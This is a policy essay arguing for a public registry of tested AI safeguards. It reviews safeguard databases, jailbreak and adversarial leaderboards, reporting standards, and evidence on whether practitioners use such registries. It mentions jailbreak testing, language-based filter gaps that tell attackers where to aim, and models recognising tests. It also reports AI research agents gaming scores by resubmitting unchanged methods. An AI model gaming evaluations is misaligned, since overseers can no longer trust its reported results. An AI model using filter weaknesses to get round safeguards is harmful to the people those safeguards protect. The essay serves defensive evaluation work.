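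The database's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, mentions "supporting evidence" for each measure. This evidence is probably a passage from the original document rather than a test result, because the researchers recorded only an identifier, a name and a description when they extracted the measures. The site calls the database "living", but in February 2026 it still gave the same totals and mentioned no effectiveness ratings.

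Two months later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) listed the MIT taxonomy among existing repositories of safeguards, but called the evidence on how well such measures work "severely limited". Many of the measures are new, and some have no sustained record in real use. Risk-management standards nevertheless call for an organisation to consider how well its safeguards operate and how they might fail. A bank that chose its safeguards from the MIT taxonomy would have to find that information elsewhere.

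### What experts expect safeguards to do

Surveys fill some of the gap with expert opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Incident reporting was rated highest, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. For filtering a model's inputs and outputs, 51 to 84 per cent agreed.

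If 84 per cent of experts agree that filters reduce a risk, the reduction could still be tiny or nearly total, because the percentage measures only agreement. "Filtering" also covers products that perform very differently, and would include PPL, which refused many ordinary questions but barely reduced harmful answers.

The survey's design also favoured high scores. Uuk and colleagues chose the measures partly because experts had recommended them for similar risks. They asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them, so the scores do not account for poor implementation. Only about six of the 76 experts came from industry, where people would know most about how companies apply these measures.

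A newer and larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers risks instead of individual measures. In late 2025, 272 experts took part using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which organisations carry on as they are and one in which they adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

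On average, the experts put the probability above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks in the first scenario and for five in the second. These counts don't show how far each estimate fell, since a drop from 20 to 9 per cent counts the same as one from 10.1 to 9.9. Saeri and colleagues say that they chose 10 per cent only as a reference level and that the figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. The experts judged the mitigations as a package, so their estimates don't show which ones they expected to help.

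The MIT AI Risk Initiative has put these results online in its *AI Priority Risk View*, which shows the change in expected severity for each risk in green if the mitigations help and in red if they make matters worse. The colours currently show only what experts expect, but a registry could use the same display because it makes harmful effects as easy to spot as beneficial ones.

### Accidents without a known cause

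The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor record failures that a list of proposals leaves out. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most attention over the most likely or most serious ones. The OECD's monitor relies on news coverage, which has the same bias.

These records seldom establish which safeguard failed. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank's chatbot helped a fraudster write convincing messages to customers. The filter may have missed the request, staff may have ignored a warning from the monitor, or the bank may have switched the filter off because it was blocking too many people. A journalist could rarely find out which of these happened. Some entries in the AI Incident Database have labels for the probable technical cause, but the people who add them usually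 have to rely on published reports.

To identify the cause, the bank or an investigator with access to its systems would have to recover the settings in use that day and repeat the request with each safeguard on and off. If they published what they found, an incident report could become evidence about the filter, though only from a single case.

### An index that grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies based on this evidence. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

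Some of the indicators are based on tests. For instance, the experts saw how each company's main model scored on public safety benchmarks, but those scores describe whole models rather than individual safeguards. Other indicators have little to do with measured effects, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

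The grades also don't show how close some results were. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 below the boundary. Because the overall score is the average of six domain scores, an extra 0.12 in one domain, less than half the distance between neighbouring grades, would have kept it at C+. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they wished, and the institute does not publish their individual grades, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation.

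The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' statements about themselves. It also found it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey.

The institute's survey asked companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside evaluators who test their models. A registry of AI safeguards should record such ties for every test it lists, because studies of education programmes by their own developers find larger effects than independent studies do.

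The institute publishes the index twice a year and keeps most of the indicators the same, so readers can follow a company over time. Similar projects have been harder to maintain. The institute says AI Lab Watch, a tracker created by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was last updated in September 2025, so a reader in October 2026 would find nothing there about models released in the past year.

### Leaderboards that test defences

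RobustBench, which began in 2020, is probably the closest thing to a list of tested defences. It covers image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. An attacker can often fool one by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences against this, and each team used to choose which attacks to test its own defence against.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, two of the researchers behind RobustBench, developed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each defence. They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

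RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In its best-known leaderboard, all the models classify the same small pictures under the same threat model, in which the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale that runs to 255, or about 3 per cent. The leaderboard also gives each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers can see whether a defence makes a model worse at ordinary classification.

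The organisers leave out defences that can defeat the standard attacks without making the model safer, such as those that add randomness to every answer. This makes the scores easier to trust but means the list covers fewer defences. A similar rule for chatbots would exclude SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of each request.

RobustBench also has a good way to handle results that turn out to be wrong. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed defence can submit it. The organisers then show the lower score as the best known figure, next to the original AutoAttack result. They also flag entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. A defence whose score is lowered stays on the list, unlike the three ratings that CrimeSolutions removed.

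JailbreakBench, a 2024 project with some of the same researchers, applies this approach to chatbots. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so testers can check for over-refusal as well as successful attacks. It also keeps the attackers' prompts so that others can rerun them. The defences it covers include SmoothLLM and a filter of the same type as PPL.

JailbreakBench would help the bank more than any of the other records, but not enough. By the approximation used earlier for rare injuries, a filter that stopped all 100 harmful requests could still let through about 3 per cent of similar ones. The first results covered models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced. The requests are also public, so a vendor could train its filter on them. The benchmark lists only general harms, with no category for a customer with a stolen card.

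*Evaluation Cards* collects results from many benchmarks in a single format. It invites developers to report their models' scores and details of the set-up, such as the software used to run the test. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Readers can trace each summary back to the underlying records, and each record has a link for corrections. These features would suit a registry of AI safeguards well. However, the entries describe models rather than safeguards, and developers who submit their own results can choose which ones to send.

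### STREAM as a form for entries

A registry also needs a form that makes entries comparable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard for a related purpose, reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets in part.

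Many of the criteria cover details whose absence caused problems in the studies described earlier. A report should state the threat model, the number of test questions, the exact model version and how uncertain the result is. If a language model scored the answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its scores with those of people or other models. It should also state what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand. The bank's limit on blocked reports of stolen cards would meet that criterion if it were published before the test.

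STREAM also calls for reporting which safeguards were active during the test. McCaslin and colleagues explain that testing a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. A registry entry for a safeguard would need results with it on and with it off.

The standard applies only to the report, so a developer could get a perfect score by fully describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. A registry would still need reviewers to judge the test itself.

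It would also have to add criteria, because STREAM has none for over-refusal, delay, cost or the number of other tests the developer ran and left out. STREAM also has no expiry condition, since it covers a single report about a particular model.

Its treatment of secrets would transfer more easily. A developer may leave dangerous details out of the public report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body confirms this in a statement. The same arrangement could work for a filter meant to block questions about weapons, since nobody should publish the prompts used to test it.

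The form seems practical. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies, and wrote sample answers, finding that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also had five people grade two real reports to see whether different readers would reach similar scores, and then clarified the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since compared recent model reports with the standard.

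### National registries of models

In 2024 Elliot McKernon and colleagues proposed that governments set up national registries in which developers would record their advanced models. The idea has made only partial progress. The United States has no national registry. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but this registration identifies companies rather than models. The EU's AI Act provides for a database in which providers must enter their high-risk AI systems. China's filing procedure for generative AI services predates the proposal.

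A registry of AI safeguards could use these records to identify when a model has changed. If developers had to record each new version, the registry could automatically mark the bank's filter as "not tested on the current version" without waiting for the vendor to report the change.

### The records compared

| Record | What each entry describes | Who supplies the evidence | Are effects measured? | Failures and side effects | How entries change |
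|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative database | A proposed measure | Researchers, from published frameworks | No | Not rated | Researchers plan a wider review |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 survey | A measure's expected effect on four risks | 76 experts | No | Experts could call a measure infeasible | One survey, no updates planned in it |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 survey | A risk, with and without mitigations | 272 experts | No | Shows where experts expect mitigations to backfire | Experts revised answers over three rounds |
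| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | A harmful event | Volunteers and the news media | No | Harms, usually without the safeguard responsible | New reports arrive continually |
| Future of Life Institute index | A company | Public documents, companies and benchmarks | For whole models | Major incidents and low benchmark scores | New edition twice a year |
| RobustBench | A defended image classifier | Researchers, using standard attacks | Yes | Successful attacks and lost accuracy | Stronger attacks lower the score |
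| JailbreakBench | An attack or defence for a chatbot | Researchers, using standard requests | Yes | Successful attacks, with harmless requests to test over-refusal | Researchers submit new results |
| *Evaluation Cards* | A model's benchmark result | Developers and other contributors | For whole models | Whatever contributors report | Correction link on each record |
| STREAM | The reporting of a test | The developer's own report | No | Asks for disagreements about the results | New versions of the standard |
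| National registries | A model, service or company | Developers and providers | No | Not designed to rate safeguards | New registrations |

The longest list of safeguards has no test results. The records that include test results cover few safeguards, partly because a leaderboard needs defences that anyone can download and run. A filter that a vendor sells as a service, or a training method used only in one company's model, cannot be tested this way without the owner's help.

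Developers may already have some of the missing results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways of documenting how well safeguards work, including in combination. A public registry could use those documents if developers agreed to release them, but it would have to treat them like any other study of a product by its own developer.

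## Whether practitioners use evidence registries

A registry improves outcomes only if practitioners know it exists, consult it, change a decision because of what they find, and get better results from the new choice than from the old one. The losses at each step compound. For example, 42 per cent of school districts have heard of a clearinghouse. If, hypothetically, a third of those consulted it before buying a programme, and a quarter of those then bought something different, the clearinghouse would change about 3.5 per cent of purchases.

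### Knowing of a registry and consulting it

The 42 per cent figure comes from a 2010 survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which asked education officials about the What Works Clearinghouse eight years after its launch. Of the 38 state education agencies that replied, 33 had heard of it. States and districts that knew of the clearinghouse generally used it only to a small or moderate extent when deciding which practices were effective.

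They said they would probably use it more if it covered more and reported sooner. People are often wrong about what they would do, but both complaints had a basis. Staff had looked at 2,669 studies, but only 226 met the clearinghouse's standards and fell within its scope, so educators often could not find a review of the programme they were considering. GAO also found that peer review had delayed 20 reports by more than six months. Over the same period, the annual cost of the contract had risen from about $5.3 million to $10.7 million.

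The federally funded National Center for Research in Policy and Practice later surveyed school and district leaders and received 733 responses, a response rate of 51.5 per cent. Respondents were most likely to get research from professional associations and conferences, and less likely to get it from the What Works Clearinghouse. Books were also a top source when leaders had to name a piece of research that had helped them, according to the National Education Policy Center.

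The same survey shows why researchers should be wary of asking people whether they use evidence. Leaders said they used research to select curriculum materials and programmes. But according to the National Center for Research in Policy and Practice, when they explained why a particular piece of research had been useful, selecting a programme was the least common reason. They more often used research to justify a programme or decision they had already made, according to Sparks (2016) in *School Leaders*.

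*School Leaders Are Confident in Using Education Research* (Holquist, 2025) describes a similar gap in a January 2025 federal survey. In the survey, 81 per cent of public school leaders were mostly or very confident about applying research, but only 34 per cent often or always used journal articles or empirical studies when working on programmes and policies. The question did not ask about clearinghouses, and a school leader who relied on a clearinghouse's summary might reasonably have answered no.

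### Changing a decision

The best experimental evidence that research can change what governments do comes from a trial with Brazilian mayors. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters, explained what trials of them had found and handed out a short summary. The session drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors.

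Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, the researchers first compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and found a difference of about 4 points. They then scaled this up to allow for the invited mayors who did not come.

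The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 20.7. This is the best-known evidence that research changes policy, but it would narrowly miss a positive rating under the rules of most clearinghouses. The beliefs of mayors and tax officials give it some support. Their estimates of how well the letters work were closer to the research findings in municipalities whose mayor had attended, and that difference was clearly significant.

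In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and more for large studies than for small ones. About a quarter did not change their minds. On average, officials changed their views about as much after disappointing results as after encouraging ones, which is a hopeful sign for a registry that publishes failures.

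The sessions were very different from a registry. The researchers picked one cheap, uncontroversial policy that worked, and a trusted association brought it to the mayors. People have to seek out a registry, where they may find 40 programmes with conflicting results. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

Even people who know the evidence often fail to act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to government communications. One city, for instance, sent some people with unpaid traffic fines a simpler letter. The cities had helped design the trials, cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand and received a short report on the results. They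 later used the tested change in 20 of the 73 cases (27 per cent).

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the change |
|---|---|
| Result negative or zero | 25% |
| Result positive but not significant | 25% |
| Result positive and significant | 30% |
| City already sent the letter or message | 67% |
| City sent it for the first time in the trial | 12% |

Adoption by cities depended heavily on whether a routine existed and little on the strength of the evidence. Cities did not adopt two new communications that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. City staff correctly recalled the results in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered them, so forgetting was not the main problem.

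The existing routines were not randomly assigned, so cities may have had better reasons to keep those letters. But the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. Rewording a monthly letter takes an hour, whereas a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. City employees said that having their leaders prioritise adoption would help most and that stronger evidence would help least.

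If the bank behaved like these cities, it would be much more likely to change the settings on a filter it already runs than to add a monitor, however good the monitor's results in the registry. The comparison also suggests that an entry might matter when the bank is already renewing a contract or updating its chatbot.

### Improving outcomes

Two English trials measured whether pupils learn more when their schools receive research evidence. The *'Literacy Octopus' Dissemination Trial* (Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues, 2017) randomly divided 12,500 primary schools, over 80 per cent of those in England, into five equal groups. Four groups received different materials on teaching literacy and the fifth received nothing. One group's materials included access to Evidence 4 Impact, a searchable database of evidence-based programmes, so the trial is an unusually direct test of giving schools access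 to a registry.

Each of the four packages had an estimated effect size of 0.01 on English scores the following year, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. This narrow interval rules out any sizeable average benefit from sending the materials, but the schools that used them could have benefited more. If a tenth of schools changed their teaching and their pupils gained 0.1, the average across all schools would be 0.01, matching the trial's estimate. The evaluators did not record who opened the database.

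In *Evidence-based literacy support*, Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017) did record engagement in a smaller trial of 823 schools, some of which also received invitations to events, training or webinars. Just over four in ten of the 540 schools offered help did not engage at all. None of the nine versions of that help detectably improved pupils' English or teachers' use of research, though few teachers returned the questionnaire on research use. The intervals here are wider, typically about −0.12 to 0.12, so a modest benefit remains possible. Schools that engaged more did no better, so low engagement is a less convincing explanation for the result.

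Teachers said they lacked time and wanted evidence that showed them what to do in the classroom. A rating that a programme "works" provides little of that guidance. An engineer at the bank would similarly need the filter's settings and installation steps as well as its grade.

### When a rating opens funding

Governments can get indifferent practitioners to use evidence by making funding depend on it. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main US federal law on schools, defines the evidence tiers that the What Works Clearinghouse now uses. Districts that spend federal school-improvement money on struggling schools must choose interventions from the top three tiers. They do not need a clearinghouse's rating, and the law's text lets an intervention qualify with one suitable study that found a significant benefit. A district can therefore choose an intervention first and look for a study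 to support it afterwards, which Sparks found leaders often did anyway.

Child welfare has stricter rules. Under the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, the federal government reimburses states for certain services meant to keep children out of foster care, but only if a federal clearinghouse, separate from California's CEBC, has given the programme one of its top three ratings. At least half of a state's spending on these services must go to programmes rated "well-supported". Cohen reports in *The Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse* that states have filled their plans mostly with well-supported programmes. By August 2024, 31 states had included Parents as Teachers, a home-visiting programme, and 25 had included Motivational Interviewing, a short form of counselling.

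No survey of school leaders shows nearly as much influence on choices. But some of these programmes were already popular, so the law does not explain every state's decision to list them. Federal reimbursement was also lower than the plans suggest, at $182 million in the 2024 financial year for about 18,300 children a month. One reason may be that states can claim only when no other source, such as public health insurance, will pay.

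Cohen, a former foster care social worker and a severe critic of the law, argues that the ratings mean little. A programme can be rated well-supported if two studies each find one significant benefit and at least one benefit lasts a year, even if dozens of other comparisons find no significant effect. Healthy Families America, another home-visiting programme, earned the top rating from six studies. Those studies found five benefits on parents' reports of maltreatment and none on 99 measures that were more objective, such as injuries and reports to the authorities.

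The number of comparisons supports her complaint, because each one gives a useless programme another chance to succeed by luck, as with CrimeSolutions' separate ratings for each outcome. Those six studies contained at least 120 comparisons, or about 20 each. If the comparisons were independent and the programmes useless, about 40 per cent of such studies would show a significant benefit by luck, and the chance that at least two of the six did so would be about three in four. The true chance is lower, partly because the requirement for a lasting benefit rules out some programmes that succeed by luck, but it is still far too high for a rule used to allocate federal money.

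The money also encourages states to apply a rating more broadly than its evidence supports. The clearinghouse rates Motivational Interviewing as well-supported for treating substance abuse, usually in one to three sessions. On parents' substance abuse, it counted 16 favourable comparisons, 2 unfavourable and 91 with no effect, and 11 of the favourable ones came from a single study of heavy-drinking college students. The District of Columbia nevertheless won approval to claim funding for Motivational Interviewing as part of case management for all the families it serves at home. Case management, in which a social worker visits the family and checks that the children are safe, has no rating of its own. Cohen considers it possibly the most important service and thinks the government should simply pay for it.

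Programmes without the money for trials lose out as well. The Child Welfare League of America, which Cohen quotes, objects that rigorous studies cost more than many states, tribes and programmes can afford, especially those serving Black and Native families and rural areas. Cohen replies that the clearinghouse sets strict standards for each study but requires very little of the results taken together. Both complaints can be true, because a small, untested programme gets nothing, while a large one with many studies can point to two good results among them.

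### What happened to DARE

Schools kept using Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE) long after unfavourable evidence appeared. The programme began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sent police officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues pooled eight evaluations and found an average effect size of 0.06 on drug use, which was too small to matter much and not statistically significant. GAO reviewed the long-term evaluations in 2003 and found no significant difference in illicit drug use between pupils who had taken DARE and those who had not. By then the programme had spread to most US school districts.

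The evidence did have an effect, largely through funding. In the late 1990s the Department of Education began requiring schools to spend its drug-prevention money on programmes backed by research, and DARE was not on the lists of approved programmes. Carol Weiss, who studied how organisations use evaluations, and her colleagues found that some districts dropped DARE for this reason, and called this "imposed use".

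In 2009 DARE's organisers also replaced the curriculum with keepin' it REAL, which had done well in middle-school trials where ordinary teachers delivered it. DARE had police officers deliver it, and also offered a version for younger children. As with Motivational Interviewing in Washington, the organisation applied a good result to something the trials had not tested. The programme was still called DARE, so it would have been hard to tell from a registry that rated programmes by name whether the old results still applied.

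The evidence on DARE mostly showed no effect rather than harm, so officials could keep the programme for other reasons, such as better relations between children and the police. Scared Straight is a harder test of whether officials act on evidence, because they kept the visits even after trials had pointed to harm. Publishing a failure seems to end a programme's use mainly when someone who controls money or permission acts on it.

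### Who might consult a record of AI safeguards

None of these experiments and surveys involved AI companies, so any claim about how deployers choose safeguards, or whether a registry would change their choices, is conjecture.

Safety teams at AI developers would probably find the registry easiest to use. They can read raw results, they already run tests, and they could use a record of failures to avoid repeating them. But they might need it least for their own products, because they hold private results that are more recent than anything public. A deployer such as the bank needs the registry more but, like the head teachers in the English trials, has less time and expertise. It might never visit the registry itself and rely on a consultant or trade association that does.

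Procurement officers may be more promising, since they already work through a list of questions before signing a contract. Adding "which tests of this version has the vendor disclosed?" to that list would change an existing routine, the kind of change the US cities were good at making. A registry could supply the answer when the officers need it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. They propose audits by independent experts with access to companies' confidential information, and recommend that governments require such audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They doubt that public information can be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and require expertise to interpret.

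That is a fair objection to relying on a public registry alone, but audits and registries provide different information. An auditor can establish that the bank's filter is switched on and does what the vendor claims. To judge whether its results are good, the auditor would want to know how other filters performed on the same test. Auditors could also contribute entries to the registry, if their clients agreed. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, so audit findings and registry entries could share expiry rules.

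Insurers have a financial reason to consult a registry, since a safeguard that prevents losses should lower the cost of cover. But registry entries would give the rate of harmful answers in tests. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how often harmful answers lead to claims and how much money they cost, which tests of a filter can't measure.

Regulators could create demand by law, though much depends on the wording, as two California bills from 2025 illustrate. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency that published information about them. That could help the bank find an auditor, but it would not have required anyone to compare safeguards. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some legal protection. A body that had to decide whether a developer's precautions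 were adequate would have a much stronger reason to consult test results. Developers would also have a strong reason to press for generous ratings, because a certificate could help them a great deal in court.

A law that protected only companies with highly rated safeguards would risk repeating the problems in child welfare. Vendors would look for two favourable results among many, and companies would get no protection for using a safeguard against a new attack until someone had paid to test it. A milder rule would require a company to state which tests it had considered, including unfavourable ones, and explain its choice. The bank could still use an untested monitor, but it would have to say that nobody had tested it.

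## The case for a public registry of tested AI safeguards, premise by premise

The argument for a public registry of tested AI safeguards has six premises:

1. AI safeguards differ in effect, and some do harm.
2. The people who choose safeguards cannot now tell which ones work.
3. Reviewers can grade test results and keep the grades current.
4. Companies and researchers will report their failures.
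5. Publishing the results helps defenders more than attackers.
6. Users will act on what they read.

If all six premises are true, a registry should reduce the harm that AI systems do. But an argument with this many premises can be weak even if each is plausible. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. This calculation understates the argument's strength a little, because a premise can be partly true. A registry that received reports of only half of all failures would still be more useful to the bank than vendors' product pages.

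### Safeguards differ, and buyers cannot tell them apart

Even if safeguards perform very differently in tests, there may be no general ranking of them, because results can depend heavily on the model. One of the 11 chatbot defences described earlier worked well on one model but made another refuse most ordinary questions. This is a good objection to a league table of methods, but it makes a record of results for particular versions and models more valuable, because a deployer cannot rely on a safeguard's reputation elsewhere.

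Side effects are also hard to guess from a description. Bengio and colleagues report that unlearning methods, which are meant to remove harmful capabilities from a model, may not be robust and can have unintended effects on its other capabilities. A buyer who knew only what the method was for would not expect either problem.

The bank should still test the filters itself, because no outside test will use requests from the bank's customers. But each precise comparison takes thousands of answers. If 200 deployers each compared ten filters, they would run 2,000 tests and repeat much of one another's work. With a registry, the bank could narrow ten filters to two and test only those. A small company with no testing staff would benefit even more.

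### Reviewers can grade the results and keep up

Some results are hard to grade because models may recognise they are being tested. Reviewers can note that doubt in an entry but cannot remove it. Reviewers may also receive more results than they can handle, as happened at the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software security flaws.

People who find a security flaw report it through a programme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then add details to its National Vulnerability Database, such as a severity score and the product versions affected. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a government watchdog's report on NIST's management of the database. The analysts' contract lapsed in February 2024, although NIST had two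 years' notice, and the database lacked adequate staff until late November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

The analysts then processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But submissions had risen by 263 per cent since 2020, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). In April 2026 NIST conceded that it could not clear the backlog and said it would move the older entries to a "Not Scheduled" category. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers already exploit and to flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses. NIST admitted that these rules may miss some high-impact flaws, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

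Some of the work was unnecessary. The watchdog found that nearly 80 per cent of submissions already had a severity score, and that a second agency was using the same contractor, often for the same tasks on the same flaws.

A registry of AI safeguards could be similarly flooded with entries. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study co-written by Anthropic researchers, used AI agents to invent training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The study produced 1,601 methods across all its runs.

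Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for training. Reviewing the results would be far more expensive. If two reviewers each spent a day on every method, reviewing all 1,601 would take about 3,200 working days, or more than 14 years for one person.

Most of these methods would never need a review, because nobody would propose using them. But a registry that reviewed only the best method for each problem would have to record how many methods it was chosen from. Each was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 were useless and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard errors above the average. With a standard error of 2 points, it would appear to gain about 5 points.

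Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method for each of the ten problems still beat the untrained model. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. A registry could require a fresh test of this kind before a reviewer looks at a method.

Software could do some of the screening. In a later experiment, an agent tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The system automatically rejected any set that significantly worsened one of the ten problems, increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested. The model trained on the best set scored 65 per cent on safety, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

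Reviewers could not keep up with everything that automated researchers invent, but they could probably keep up if they covered only safeguards that deployers use or are about to buy.

### Companies will report their failures

Companies have rarely reported failures without pressure. More than half of the unfavourable antidepressant trials described earlier were never published in a journal. The reply to this objection therefore depends on what regulators, funders and large customers demand, not on goodwill.

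Automation removes one common excuse for not publishing null results, that writing them up takes weeks. In the Anthropic study, each agent had to describe its method before training began. The system froze that description and posted it for the other agents to read, along with the score, good or bad. An AI developer with a system like this would already have a record of its failures and would only have to decide whether to release it.

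Automated researchers can also report selectively. Chen and colleagues' monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, much as a vendor might rerun a test until its filter passes. The monitor was itself an AI model, so the true number may be higher. A registry could expose this by requiring each entry to state the number of runs as well as the best result.

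The registry could also find some failures without the vendor's help by buying a filter and testing it. This would not work for training methods that a developer uses only on its own models.

### Publication helps defenders more than attackers

A report that a filter has failed is useful to anyone who wants to get past it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to weigh this risk. It depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they can use it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix can spread.

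The attackers who gain most from publication have enough skill to use a published attack but not enough to invent it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A professional fraud gang may already know how to beat the bank's filter, but a petty criminal might only need a working prompt to copy.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

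Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often closer to the lock problem because it exploits social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, nobody could patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They were writing about research that could enable misuse, such as text generators, not about tests of safeguards. A chatbot filter is somewhere between software and locks in how easily it can be fixed. The vendor can update it for every customer at once, but the update may block one wording of an attack and miss another. A weakness in a model's training may take months to correct.

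Delay is also riskier than it was in 2020. In ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*, Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, warns that attackers can use AI to generate attack code from a detailed notice about a flaw. She says that reports still take weeks to process, while attackers need only hours. If AI can turn a description into a working attack, people with less skill could exploit published flaws.

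The details of a failure are not equally dangerous, however. The ratings below are rough judgements for the bank's filter.

| Detail | Use to a deployer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless requests blocked | High | Very low |
| Share of harmful requests that got through | High | Low |
| Results for each type of attack or language | High | Moderate |
| Settings in use at a named bank | Low | High |
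| Working prompts, or software that generates them | Low, except for retesting | Very high |

The results for each type of attack are the hardest to handle because they can help both attackers and the organisations that use the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 40 per cent in Welsh. Even if the registry entry contained no prompts, a fraudster who read those figures would know to write in Welsh, but a bank with Welsh-speaking customers would need the same figures.

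#### How software security handles delay

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the update.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of earlier public notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the notice warns companies that build the faulty component into their own products. These companies often wait a long time for a fix that already exists. A bank that uses another company's filter is in the same position.

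Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* is the trial's public log. The fixes it lists for 2026 took between 0 and 101 days. It also lists overdue reports, including five about Google's own Pixel and Android products, three of them from March 2026. A company can therefore publish embarrassing information about itself if it has committed to a rule beforehand.

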